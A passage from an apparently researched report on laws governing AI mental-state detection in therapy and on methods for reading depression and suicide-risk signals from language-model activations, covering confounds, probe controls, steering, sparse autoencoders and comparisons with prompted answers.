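Seven states had banned AI therapy chatbots by November 2026 (Ruder, 2026, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*). Several legislatures borrowed much of the Illinois Act, but at least two considered its ban on detecting mental states and dropped it.

Colorado's bill, as introduced, would have stopped professionals from using AI to detect emotions or mental states. A draft of the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Restrictions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Relating to Psychotherapy Services* (2026) shows that a House committee had removed that wording by March 2026. The final act, in force since August 2026, lets professionals use AI to collect mood ratings, track how often symptoms occur and analyse a client's progress, as long as they review the output. A therapist there could probably use a readout as one source of information,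 though not to make a diagnosis without review.

Colorado is also stricter than Illinois about consent in that a therapist can't turn a client away for refusing to let AI record or transcribe sessions. The client's first written consent covers later sessions unless the purpose or manner of use materially changes. Adding symptom scores to a transcription tool seems to be such a change.

The Rhode Island House version of the *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026) originally included both the ban on detection and the exception for physicians. The version that the General Assembly passed has neither and exempts approved research and FDA-cleared tools. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) has covered physicians from the start. It lets mental health professionals use AI tools that comply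 with federal health privacy law if the professionals review and approve the services.

Other states regulate what companies offer. *State laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a survey by an app maker, describes a Tennessee law against advertising AI as a qualified mental health professional. Utah allows mental health chatbots but bans companies from selling what users type. Nevada bans AI that is "specifically programmed" to provide mental health care. It also bars clinicians from using AI in direct care, which might rule out a readout. California's legislature passed a bill on AI therapy with only one vote against, but the governor vetoed it on 30 September 2026 (LegiScan, *Mental health professionals*, 2026).

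Moen also counts twelve laws, across eleven states, that require companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. To comply, companies need a way to recognize such thoughts, so these states require consumer chatbots to do something close to what Illinois forbids therapists to do with AI. Spotting "I want to kill myself" takes less inference than finding hidden risk in a conversation about work. But companies that want to catch indirect statements will need something closer to a readout, and neither they nor their users have a clear line between recognizing a statement and inferring hidden risk.

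### Voice and text in European law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines an emotion recognition system as AI that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data come from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as face or voice. A readout from a model that processes a patient's voice could therefore be an emotion recognition system, but the same readout from a model that processes typed messages probably would not be.

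A transcript is harder to classify because it comes from speech, but a readout that receives only the words doesn't use pitch, pauses or tone. On the most natural reading of these rules, it counts as typed text. A clinic could then move a tool outside the rules by transcribing the speech first, even if the scores were just as revealing.

The Act bans AI that infers emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The article containing the ban doesn't mention biometric data, but in guidelines from February 2025 the European Commission reads it together with the definition and concludes that the ban covers inferring emotion from the way someone types but not from written text. The guidelines are not binding, so a court could disagree.

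The Commission reads the medical exception narrowly, so it covers uses such as treatment but doesn't let employers look for burnout or depression among staff. An employer who ran a depression readout on recorded phone calls would therefore risk a large fine, but running it on staff emails would not break this rule. The distinction makes little sense as protection for workers, who may reveal more in an email than in their tone of voice.

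Emotion recognition is legal outside workplaces and schools, but whoever uses it must generally tell the people exposed to it. The Act also classes such systems as high-risk, so their makers have further duties.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, fills much of the gap for text. It gives special protection to data that reveal a person's physical or mental health. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about officials' declarations of interests, that this protection extends to sensitive facts that someone could infer from other data. In a 2023 case involving Meta, it added that the protection applies even when the information is wrong or the company wasn't trying to obtain it. A suicidality score attached to a named person is therefore likely to count as health data, whether or not the score is accurate.

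An organization can process such data only on certain grounds, including the person's explicit consent and medical care by a professional with a duty of secrecy. A clinic could rely on either, but an employer would struggle to rely on consent because European regulators doubt that workers feel free to refuse. The GDPR comes closer than the AI Act to the moral objection because its rules depend on what someone learns about a person, whether from their voice or their words.

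It is less clear whether activations count as health data before anyone computes a score from them. If they do, almost any chatbot that discusses people's feelings routinely processes health data. If they don't, a company could store activations now and decide later what to look for, although computing the scores would then need its own legal basis.

### The cost of a ban

Opponents of a ban point out that failing to notice that a patient is suicidal is also a harm, often a worse one than an unnecessary conversation. A therapist who hears dozens of clients a week may overlook a remark that software would flag. If a readout reliably caught such remarks, forbidding therapists to use it would lead to preventable deaths.

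Nobody has yet shown that machine inference of mental states benefits patients, so Illinois's ban currently gives up only a possible benefit. This makes a temporary ban on routine use easier to defend. It also makes the lack of a research exception harder to defend, because researchers need patients' sessions to find out what benefit, if any, patients are losing.

Opponents also say that screening questionnaires already infer mental states. A clinician who adds up nine PHQ-9 answers and suspects depression has inferred something the patient never said outright. But the patient knows about the questionnaire and controls the answers. Specific consent would reduce that difference, since a patient could agree to have her sessions scored and see the results. She still couldn't choose her score, and some patients who hide suicidal thoughts would refuse. Therapists would have to accept missing some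 of the people a secret readout might have found, as they already do when patients leave a question blank.

The most damaging objection is that a ban on professionals doesn't cover consumer chatbots. The Illinois ban on detection applies to licensed professionals, and the Act exempts self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy. A company whose general-purpose chatbot makes no such claim could infer a user's mood, while the user's therapist would break the law by doing the same with a transcript. Restricting supervised tools also does nothing for people who turn to chatbots. *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, from the office of Senator Steve Padilla, notes that their number is growing and that nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers.

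The gap partly reflects the powers states used. *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) reports that the bans rely largely on states' authority to license mental health professionals. This approach also produces odd divisions between professions. Baker (2026), a clinician who asked Rhode Island senators to oppose their bill as written, objected that it covered mental health and substance use providers but left out physicians, pastoral counsellors and providers in schools.

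Supporters of restriction can rightly answer that these are reasons to extend the rules to companies. The consent argument is strongest against a readout run without a person's knowledge by someone who owes them no duty of care. It gives much less support to banning a therapist from using a readout when the therapist explains the score, gets the client's agreement and checks the score in conversation. Colorado's rules for therapists come closer to making this distinction than Illinois's do. A rule for employers, insurers and chatbot companies would have to cover text as well as voice, and inspectors would need access to the software that runs the model.

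## Does the readout carry the symptom or something that accompanies it?

A probe that predicts depression relies on something in the activations that correlates with depression. That could be low mood, but it could also be the length of the transcript, whether the patient sees a therapist, or which questions the clinician asked. Such clues are harder to spot in clinical interviews than the bullet points that Zhu and colleagues noticed.

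### A depression detector that ignored the patient

The best-documented case comes from DAIC-WOZ, a collection of 189 interviews that many researchers use to train depression detectors. A person in another room controls an animated interviewer called Ellie, which has a fixed set of 191 prompts. Each participant has a score on the PHQ-8, the PHQ-9 without the question about death and self-harm.

Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, trained classifiers on 107 interviews and tested them on 35, including 12 with depressed participants. They trained each classifier twice, once on only the participants' words and once on only Ellie's. They measured success with the F1 score:

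$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of depressed people the classifier flags, $FP$ the number of people without depression it flags, and $FN$ the number of depressed people it misses. The final score is the average of F1 for the depressed group and F1 for the others. A classifier that called everyone healthy would score 0.40.

A Longformer, a language model built for long documents, scored 0.72 from the participants' words and 0.84 from Ellie's, classifying 26 and 30 people correctly. A graph network that ignores word order scored 0.85 and 0.88, and its two versions differed by only one false alarm. Flagging only people whom both versions flagged raised the score to 0.90, the best result from text alone on this dataset at the time.

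Ellie has no symptoms, but her prompts can reveal a participant's diagnosis because her operator chooses follow-up questions. Participants who say they have had a diagnosis of depression may then be asked "do you still go to therapy now" and "why did you stop". In one interview, the graph network relied on only four of Ellie's questions. Most of these follow-up questions come in the second half of her prompts. The Longformer did as well with that half alone as with all the prompts, but scored 0.60 with only the first half.

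Some of the same researchers later repeated the comparison on more data in *When Consistency Becomes Bias* (Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues, 2026). They added DAIC-WOZ interviews that had not been used to choose the models, and ANDROIDS, a set of Italian interviews with 64 depressed people and 52 controls. The table gives the study's average F1 scores.

| Interviews | Classifier | Participant's words | Interviewer's words |
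|---|---|---|---|
| DAIC-WOZ, the original 35 | Longformer | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| DAIC-WOZ, the original 35 | Graph network | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| DAIC-WOZ, 47 held out | Longformer | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| DAIC-WOZ, 47 held out | Graph network | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| ANDROIDS | Longformer | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| ANDROIDS | Graph network | 0.93 | 0.97 |

The shortcut is real, but it is weaker in DAIC-WOZ than the 2024 figures suggest. On the held-out interviews, the Longformer did much better with the participants' words than with Ellie's. The graph network's scores fell by about 0.26 whichever words it used, probably in part because the researchers had picked its best settings on only 35 interviews. In ANDROIDS, the interviewers had instructions to say as little as possible, yet their words still gave almost perfect classification.

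A readout could pick up the same clue from Ellie's questions even if it averaged only the activations for the patient's words, because attention makes the activation for a patient's "yes" depend on the question before it. Researchers can delete the questions before running the model, as Ye, Yu and Zhang (2026) did in *A Multi-Agent Audit Framework for High-Stakes Reasoning* when they used language models to estimate PHQ-8 scores. But a bare "yes" then means nothing, and longer answers still reveal what Ellie asked, as when one participant replied that they hadn't gone to therapy since they were a teenager.

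### Random labels and shuffled labels

A probe can also score well by memorizing its training texts. Each activation has 5,376 numbers, so a linear probe could almost certainly separate Zhu and colleagues' 51 excerpts into any two groups, even random ones. Its accuracy on the texts used to train it is therefore no evidence that it detects the symptom.

Testing on new texts doesn't solve the problem if something recurs in them. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that predict parts of speech, where the same words turn up in training and testing. They gave each word a random label, the same one every time it appeared, and trained a second probe to predict those labels. They reasoned that a probe could succeed at this control task only by memorizing which label went with which word. Selectivity is the difference between the two results:

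$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

Linear probes turned out to be more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy, which is a good reason to prefer them.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks for giving each word a single fixed label, which makes them easy to memorize and unlike real language. In English, for example, "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the activations came from a model with random weights. Control accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as on the probe's capacity to memorize.

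For symptom readouts, the bigger limitation is that random labels are unrelated to everything, including the misleading clues. A classifier trained on Ellie's prompts would have failed to predict random labels for new participants, so it would have looked highly selective. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, therefore goes too far when it says that high selectivity indicates that a representation genuinely encodes the target property. A clue that merely accompanies the property would also produce high selectivity.

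A better control preserves the suspected clue and removes any other information about the label. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests whether activations recorded during a model's reasoning predict success on a question. Success rates varied with position in the reasoning, so a probe could predict success partly by detecting position. The researchers therefore shuffled the real labels among activations from the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. The real probes' AUCs were higher than the control probes' by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another, so the real probes were detecting more than position.

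Researchers could shuffle the symptom labels among passages from the same source, or among patients at the same clinic. A probe that detects only the source would do as well with the shuffled labels as with the real ones. On Zhu and colleagues' new passages, a score that detected only whether a text came from Reddit would have an AUC of about 0.72 for suicidality, so a suicidality readout tested on those passages has to beat 0.72 rather than 0.5.

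Hewitt and Liang's original idea is useful when each patient supplies several passages. Researchers could give every patient a random label, train a probe on some of each patient's passages and test it on the rest. If the probe predicts the random labels better than chance, it can recognize individual patients by their jobs, families or turns of phrase, and it might predict the real labels the same way.

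### Simple baselines and stricter splits

The easiest check is to train a logistic regression on how often each word occurs in a passage. If the readout does no better than this regression, there is little reason to use a model with 27 billion parameters. A model can perform well using vocabulary alone. On the original 35 DAIC-WOZ interviews, the graph network that ignored word order did better than the Longformer when both used the participants' words.

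Two other baselines take almost no extra work. One uses only the length of the passage. The other uses activations from a model with random weights, which shows how much a probe can learn from an untrained model. Hewitt and Liang found that one layer of ELMo, an early language model, was hardly better than a random-weight baseline at predicting parts of speech, although it was much more selective.

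How researchers divide their data matters as much as the baseline. All of one patient's passages should go into either the training set or the test set, so that a probe can't benefit from recognizing the patient. The best test also holds out a whole source, such as one clinic. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), a study of how models judge people's behaviour, describes a similar precaution. The researchers trained probes on seven types of scenario and tested them on an eighth. They also trained separate probes for each language, so that no probe was trained on a translation of a test item.

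Testing a probe on a held-out source can't reveal that it relies on a clue every source shares. If clinicians everywhere ask depressed patients about therapy, a probe that relies on those questions will work in a new clinic too. It may not fail until someone uses it on a diary or a phone call, or on a patient who has recovered but still sees a therapist.

### Changing the activation

Even a probe that passes these checks shows only that the information is present. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers change the activation and watch the output. They can remove a direction from an activation $h$ or add a multiple of it:

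$$h_{\text{removed}} = h - (h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}, \qquad h_{\text{added}} = h + \lambda w$$

Here $\hat{w}$ is the direction scaled to length 1, and $\lambda$ sets how much of it to add. Adding a direction this way is called steering.

This kind of evidence matters if someone claims the readout explains the model's written answer, or uses the readout to check whether the answer omitted something the model had represented. A readout doesn't need it if it only measures the patient's symptoms, because a score could track insomnia accurately even if no later layer used the information behind it.

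Ravenda, Raballo and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating through the hidden embedding space*, steered Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on two tasks built around the Beck Depression Inventory (BDI-II). Patients answer this questionnaire's 21 items on a scale from 0 to 3. In the first task, the model had to answer 1 if a Reddit post helped to answer a given item about its writer, and 0 if it didn't. For each item, the researchers took the average activation at a middle layer for right answers and subtracted the average for wrong ones.

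Without steering, the model labeled too many posts as relevant. Adding the direction at a tuned strength raised the number of irrelevant posts it correctly rejected from 4,345 to 5,136, while the number of relevant posts it recognized fell from 849 to 830. At a strength of 2, it recognized only 322 relevant posts. Subtracting the direction at the same strength reduced the number of correct rejections to 1,167.

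In the second task, the steered model filled in the BDI-II for 80 Reddit users from their posts. It placed 39 of them (48.75%) in the correct severity band out of four, which was more than it did without steering and about as many as some much larger models did. However, 34 of the users were in the severe band, so labeling everyone severe would have been correct for 42.5%.

Steering may not shift the model towards the "psychologically meaningful features" that Ravenda and colleagues describe. In their examples, each post appears once with the right answer and once with the wrong one. The subtraction that produces the steering direction therefore cancels most of what the post describes and leaves whatever distinguishes a right answer from a wrong one. About 89% of the posts in their dataset were irrelevant. If the training examples had a similar balance, the right answer was usually 0, and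 the direction might represent little more than "answer 0".

The results fit this reading, since steering one way produced more 0s and steering the other way produced more 1s. Requiring a higher probability before accepting an answer of 1 might have worked just as well. Ravenda and colleagues don't report that comparison, or the effect of steering with a random direction of the same length. Their study shows that steering along the direction changes the model's answers, but not that the direction represents a symptom or that the model uses it without steering.

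An edit can even work through a route that the model doesn't normally use. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, discusses an earlier demonstration by Makelov and colleagues. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 2 when a text mentions insomnia and 0 when it doesn't, but no later layer uses it. The second affects the model's answer but is 0 for every ordinary text. An ordinary text that mentions insomnia then has the activation (2, 0), and one that doesn't has (0, 0).

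A researcher takes the part of the first activation that lies along the diagonal direction (1, 1) and puts it into the second activation, which becomes (1, 1). The second number is no longer 0, so the answer changes. The researcher might conclude that the model uses the diagonal direction to represent insomnia, even though it normally reaches its answer some other way. This possibility also weakens the evidence from Tigges and colleagues' sentiment experiment, because they had trained their most effective direction to change the model's predictions.

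The opposite mistake is possible too. If the model represents insomnia in two places, removing one may change nothing even though the model normally uses both.

Better experiments test a narrower prediction. Removing an insomnia direction should lower the model's rating of sleep problems without changing its rating of appetite, and removing a random direction should change neither rating. The replacement values should come from the model's activations on real texts, so that the edited activation resembles one the model might produce by itself. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend such controls, but say that even a well-controlled edit doesn't fully explain how the unedited model works.

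### A diagnosis in the activations, but not in the highlighted words

People may also want to know which of a patient's words produced a score. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026), in *Behind the [MASK]*, tested this separately from whether activations contained a diagnosis. They used BERT, an older and smaller language model, to detect dementia from transcripts. Their main version learned to complete the sentence "Patient has diagnosis" with a suitable word. On 48 test transcripts, half from people with dementia, its accuracy averaged 83% over five training runs, compared with 81% for two versions that used an ordinary classifier instead.

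A probe recovered the diagnosis from the activation at the blank with an F1 of 0.80, compared with 0.47 for a probe with shuffled diagnoses. This shows that the activation was related to the diagnosis, but Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde note that probing doesn't reveal what drives the separation. They suggest that future studies probe for properties such as transcript length.

Integrated Gradients, a method that estimates how much each word pushes a prediction up or down, ranked "reach" and "cookies" among the words that pushed hardest towards dementia. Participants had been describing a drawing in which children steal cookies, so these words came from the task. The filler "uh" pushed away from dementia on average, although fillers can be a sign of cognitive impairment. SHAP, the other method tested, gave the same direction for only 11 of 20 leading words.

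They then hid the words that supposedly supported a dementia prediction and restored them. If the explanation were faithful, restoring the words should have raised the predicted probability of dementia. Restoring the top 20% of words raised it by about 0.08 in the ordinary classifiers but lowered it by 0.035 in the main version. The main version, which had the most recoverable diagnosis, therefore had the least faithful explanations.

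Highlighting the words behind a Symptom Vector score could also mislead people. The arithmetic would be correct, but each token's activation also reflects earlier words. "Night" might score high because "I can't sleep" came earlier in the sentence. Developers should delete the highlighted words, run the model again and check that the score falls.

### Sparse autoencoders

An averaged direction contains everything its texts have in common. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate those ingredients without any labels. It is a small neural network that turns an activation $h$ into a long list of numbers $z$, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

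$$\hat{h} = b + Dz$$

Each column of $D$ is a direction, called a feature, and the number in $z$ says how much of it to add. Training minimizes

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(z)$$

where the first term is the error in rebuilding the activation and the second discourages the network from using many features at once. Ideally, a passage about sleepless nights would use one feature for insomnia and others for English prose and descriptions of illness. Researchers could then score the insomnia feature alone.

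A feature's name is a guess based on the texts that activate it most. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend testing the guess on new texts, including similar ones without the symptom. They also describe experiments in which autoencoders trained on language models with random weights sometimes got interpretability scores similar to those of autoencoders trained on real language models. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that a feature reflects anything the language model learned.

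An inactive feature is also hard to interpret. The network can divide one concept among several features, or a specialized feature can activate in place of a general one that ought to cover the case. A clinician watching only a feature that responds to most statements about suicide might see a reading of zero when a patient talks about hoarding pills, because a separate feature for medication responded instead.

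For a known target such as insomnia, Lamsiyah and colleagues suggest starting with a well-tuned probe on the original activations. In one comparison they cite, researchers tried to control which language a model wrote in. Directions computed from the original activations scored 84.5, and those from an autoencoder scored 42.3, although the two methods used different layers. Autoencoders have a clearer advantage when researchers don't know what to look for, for example when asking which features distinguish two patients with the same PHQ-9 total.

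The features also have to be reproducible. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on different amounts of data and compared their features with those of a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens. They counted a feature as recovered if its encoder weights, which detect it, and its decoder weights, which add it back, both matched the same reference feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For one common autoencoder design on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of features met this standard after 5 million tokens of training and 29% after 50 million. For another design, the figures were 28% and 47%.

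The smaller autoencoders still rebuilt activations almost as well as the reference did, so good reconstruction doesn't show that two autoencoders have found the same features. One loose match paired a feature for medical topics such as cancer with a feature for mathematical expressions and code. A hospital that retrained its autoencoder couldn't assume that its "insomnia" feature still meant the same thing, so it would need to stick to one version and validate any replacement.

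Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026), in *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience*, tried autoencoders in assessing Alzheimer's disease. They trained a language model to distinguish people with the disease from healthy people. The model was 72% accurate on ADNI, a large research dataset, and 55% on a second dataset, BrainLAT, without further training. They passed the model's last layer through an autoencoder, applied six explanation methods and trained another network to combine the results.

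The combined explanations changed much less when the input changed slightly. This is weak evidence that they were right, because an explanation can be consistently wrong and the combining network was trained partly for stability. The explanations were also at least as stable on BrainLAT as on ADNI, even though the model was much less accurate on BrainLAT.

### Whose symptoms are they?

A feature that responds only to insomnia might still respond when the insomnia is someone else's or in the patient's past. Patients talk about their parents and children, films they have seen and how they felt ten years ago. The table gives invented examples and shows how a readout of the patient's current sleep should respond to each.

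| What the patient says | Whose state it describes | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| "I've hardly slept this week." | The patient's, now | High |
| "My sister has hardly slept this week." | Another person's | No change |
| "I hardly slept the winter Dad died, but I'm fine now." | The patient's, in the past | Low |
| "The detective in my book hardly sleeps." | A fictional character's | No change |
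| "I'm losing sleep over which sofa to buy." | A joke | No change |

Researchers who label text by hand already make some of these distinctions. *X-pressing Intimacy* (2026), a study of Twitter posts, separates accounts of personal experience from jokes, quotations and information about other people. It gives "That actor is so attractive I wanna die" its lowest rating for disclosure. Ravenda and colleagues' task also required the model to reject a post about a friend who was feeling down.

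*How Mental Health Self-Disclosure Becomes Visible* (2026) notes that earlier studies identified people with a condition by their own statements that they had it, but didn't separate what they wrote before such a statement from what they wrote afterwards. A probe trained on both could learn how people talk about a diagnosis they already have. It would then be least useful for people who don't yet know they are ill.

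Labels can also come from the wrong point of view. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (2026) reports that observers agree more with each other than with the speaker about the speaker's emotion. A probe trained on observers' labels may therefore learn how people come across rather than how they feel. Zhu and colleagues' labels have the same limitation.

Researchers studying emotion inside models have begun to separate the user's emotion from the model's reply. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) describes probing all 29 levels of a model for the emotion in a user's message, then comparing the activations for the message with those for the reply. A symptom readout must make a finer distinction, because a patient may mention her own insomnia and her sister's in the same sentence.

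Averaging activations over a passage makes it harder to separate a patient's symptoms from other things she talks about. According to *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025), emotion remains detectable in a model's activations after hundreds of tokens. If a patient spends five minutes on her mother's depression and then describes her own week, the activations for the second part may still carry emotion from the first. Scoring only the sentences about the patient wouldn't fully solve this unless the model processed them separately.

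The Symptom Vectors are poorly suited to distinguishing a speaker's own symptoms from someone else's, because Zhu and colleagues' third-person rewriting removed the difference between "I can't sleep" and "she can't sleep". Their results can't show whether the vectors would respond differently to the two.

### Controls that would convince a sceptic

A convincing study would plan for these rival explanations before collecting data. Researchers could record interviews with a few hundred patients at three or more clinics, asking everyone the same open questions in the same order, with no follow-up questions. They would train the readout on data from all but one clinic and test it on data from the remaining one. The table gives a control for each rival explanation and the result that would count as failure.

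| Rival explanation | Control | The readout fails if |
|---|---|---|
| The probe recognizes the clinic or the patient | Shuffle labels within each clinic, and keep each patient on one side of the split | It does no better than with shuffled labels |
| Vocabulary or length is enough | Train on word counts and on length alone | It does no better than these baselines |
| The interviewer gives the answer away | Train on the interviewer's words alone | The interviewer's words predict the label equally well |
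| The symptom belongs to someone else or to the past | Change only the person or the time in matched sentences | Its score stays as high as for the patient's current symptom |
| The score reflects distress in general | Change one symptom and keep the others the same | Other symptom scores move as much as the intended one |

To claim that the model also uses the symptom in its written answers, researchers would need to add or remove the direction in the model's activations on data from the held-out clinic. They would compare the effect with that of several random directions of equal length, and check whether the model's answers about other symptoms change. A sceptic should also ask for a second training run from a different random starting point, especially if the readout comes from an autoencoder.

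The matched sentences are the best place to start because they need no patients. A clinician could write 200 sets like the ones about sleep in an afternoon or two, and researchers could score them the same day with Zhu and colleagues' published vectors. If "my sister has hardly slept" scored as high as "I've hardly slept", researchers would know to fix that before recruiting anyone.

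## Do readouts agree with patients' scores, and do they add to the model's answers?

Readouts agree moderately well with people's self-reported questionnaire scores. It is much less clear whether they give a clinician any information that the same model's written answer wouldn't. Few researchers have compared the two on the same texts, and the readout did slightly better in some comparisons and slightly worse in others.

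### Depressive states in Mistral-7B

Onysk and Huys (2025), in *Objective quantification of mood states using large language models*, tried both methods on text from the 422 people in their original study, who signed up through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Of these, 148 came from the general population, 49 said they experienced depression, and 225 said they had also been diagnosed with it. Onysk and Huys later retitled the paper, recruited more participants and added an experiment, so figures from different versions don't describe the same sample.

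Participants typed replies to 12 open questions, with 90 seconds and a minimum of 30 words for each. The first question covered well-being in general, the next three covered groups of symptoms, and the last eight each matched one question on the PHQ-9. None covered suicidal thoughts. Participants then filled in the PHQ-9, the GAD-7 anxiety questionnaire, and the 20-question Self-rating Depression Scale (SDS).

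The first analysis used the model's written answers. The researchers gave Mistral-7B-OpenOrca, a small open model, one open-ended question, the participant's reply and the matching multiple-choice question. The model chose an option 50 times, and the researchers averaged its choices. The average correlated with the participant's own choice at 0.52 to 0.84, depending on the question. The abstract presents these figures prominently, and a reader could easily mistake them for results about the model's internals.

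Criterion overlap affects this comparison, because one open question asks about situations "when you felt down, depressed, or hopeless" and the matching PHQ-9 item is "Feeling down, depressed, or hopeless". A participant who replies that this happens almost every day has almost answered the PHQ-9 item. Even so, the model's ratings were too high overall, and they varied a lot for people who reported no symptom, perhaps because people rarely say that something doesn't bother them.

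The overlap is smaller when the model fills in a questionnaire that wasn't the source of the open questions. Onysk and Huys had the model answer every item of all three questionnaires from each of the eight replies, then averaged the totals. These averages correlated with participants' real totals at 0.73 to 0.85. Some overlap remains, though, because the SDS also asks about sleep, appetite and hopelessness.

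In the second analysis, the researchers recorded the activation for the last token of each question and reply, at every third layer, and averaged the activations over each participant's replies. They compressed each average to 221 numbers. They then trained a ridge regression, a linear regression that keeps its weights small to reduce overfitting, on 283 people and tested it on 97.

The regression predicted scores on four factors of the SDS. A factor is a group of questions that people tend to answer alike, and these four roughly covered hopelessness and apathy, physical and emotional distress, clear thinking, and appetite and weight. Layer 17, about halfway through the model, worked best. The readout predicted the first two factors fairly well and the last two less well, perhaps because each of the last two rests mainly on two questions.

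Suicidality is the most informative test in the study because no open question asked about it. The readout's correlation with participants' suicidality ratings was 0.499, compared with 0.547 for the model's written answers and 0.595 for participants' answers to the other PHQ-9 questions.

That last figure is a useful benchmark because someone who knows only how sad, tired and sleepless a person is can already guess at their suicidality. A readout that reaches 0.499 may therefore have picked up only general distress. The gap between the readout's correlation and that of the written answers is too small to interpret, since with 97 people the 95% confidence interval around 0.499 runs from about 0.33 to 0.64. The study gives no sign that the activations held an advantage, but it doesn't show that the written answers are better either.

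In the later version, Onysk and Huys recruited 770 people for the first study and kept 704 after exclusions. They also trained a sparse autoencoder using participants' symptom ratings, so that parts of it would track particular PHQ-9 questions. For the new experiment, 553 other people listened to cheerful or gloomy diary entries, retyped them, and wrote a continuation. The low-mood readout scored the gloomy continuations much higher, which is reassuring but unsurprising, since the participants were told to write in that mood.

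People whose continuations scored higher on low mood also reported a larger drop in their own mood. But Onysk and Huys pooled the cheerful and gloomy groups for this analysis, so the result may largely reflect the difference between the groups. When participants then rewrote earlier descriptions of their own mood and energy, their readout scores did not differ significantly between the groups (P = 0.152). Participants were told to put a positive slant on these descriptions, which could have hidden a real difference.

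The exercise also slightly changed how participants rated their low mood over the past two weeks (P = 0.048), although nothing about those two weeks had changed. Some disagreement between a readout and the PHQ-9 may therefore come from the questionnaire.

### Probes and answers from the same model

In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Depression Symptom Estimation*, presented at the medical AI conference AIME 2025, Merzougui, Dias and colleagues reported that asking a model directly worked better than training a probe. They had models score each PHQ-8 symptom from 0 to 3 using the DAIC-WOZ interviews. They gave some models only instructions, with no worked examples (zero-shot prompting), and trained a probe for others.

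The best prompted model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached an F1 of 0.84. The best probe, which used activations from Mistral-7B, scored 0.74. Much of this difference may be due to Gemini being the stronger model. Outsiders can't record Gemini's activations, so they can't train a probe on them.

Comparing the methods within the same model is fairer, and the result is less one-sided. Prompting scored higher than the probe for Mistral-7B (0.78 against 0.74) and Llama 3.1 8B (0.69 against 0.61), but the probe scored clearly higher for DeepSeek-R1-8B (0.73 against 0.62). The test set had only 47 interviews, of which Mistral's written answers classified 39 correctly and its probe about 38.

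Prompting estimated severity more accurately than a probe for all three models. On the PHQ-8's scale of 0 to 24, the average error was 3.45 points with prompting and 3.86 with a probe for Mistral, 4.02 and 4.23 for Llama, and 3.17 and 3.87 for DeepSeek. Fine-tuning, which means training the model itself further, still gave larger errors than the best prompted model.

The small training set probably hurt the probes. They had only 107 interviews from which to learn which of several thousand numbers matter, while a prompted model can draw on what it learned about depression in its original training. A probe trained on thousands of patients might do better. Merzougui and colleagues also warn that the models may have seen the interviews during that training, which could have given prompting an unfair advantage.

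The clearest success for a readout concerns suicide risk in Reddit posts. *Beyond Final-Token Classification* (Li, Li and Gao, 2026) used 1,635 posts by 153 people. Annotators had sorted the posts into four levels of risk (indicator, ideation, behaviour and attempt) based on a standard suicide scale. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B to answer a separate yes-or-no question about each level, then compared two ways of choosing a level.

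One method uses the margin by which the model favours "yes" over "no" as its next token. The other applies a probe to the activation at the same position in the last layer. The researchers chose the layer and settings on a third of the data and tested them on the rest, keeping each person's posts in the same set. The probe raised the F1, weighted by how common each level was, from 0.824 to 0.837, a gain with a 95% confidence interval of 0.001 to 0.026. The system recognized 54 of the 73 attempt posts (74%), up from 49 (67%).

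The mathematics shows why this isn't quite a case of a model knowing more than it says. Let $h$ be the activation at the last layer, and $\tilde h$ the same activation after the model's final rescaling. The model's preference for "yes" is

$$m = (u_{\text{yes}} - u_{\text{no}}) \cdot \tilde h$$

where $u_{\text{yes}}$ and $u_{\text{no}}$ are the fixed weights for the two tokens. The probe's score for risk level $r$ is

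$$q_r = w \cdot h + b_r$$

where $w$ is a set of trained weights and $b_r$ is a constant for that level. Both scores are weighted sums of nearly the same numbers, and the probe's advantage comes from weights fitted to labelled posts. The constants may account for some of the gain, since they let the probe set a different bar for each level of risk. Researchers could adjust the answer's margin in the same way without a probe.

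The advantage doesn't extend to every label. In a second task, Li, Li and Gao had the model detect 24 factors that raise or lower risk, such as hopelessness or social support. Replacing the model's written answers with a probe for all 24 hardly changed the F1 during development. They therefore used a shared probe for seven factors that looked promising and kept the written answers for the other 17. This raised the average F1 from 0.671 to 0.682 on new posts, but only three of the seven factors improved in both test sets. Training a separate probe for each of the seven made the results worse.

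Li, Li and Gao say that the activation makes risk easier to predict, but caution that this doesn't explain how the model reasons. The reference labels describe posts, not the people who wrote them, so nobody knows whether the extra posts came from people in greater danger.

### Voice diaries and Beck scores

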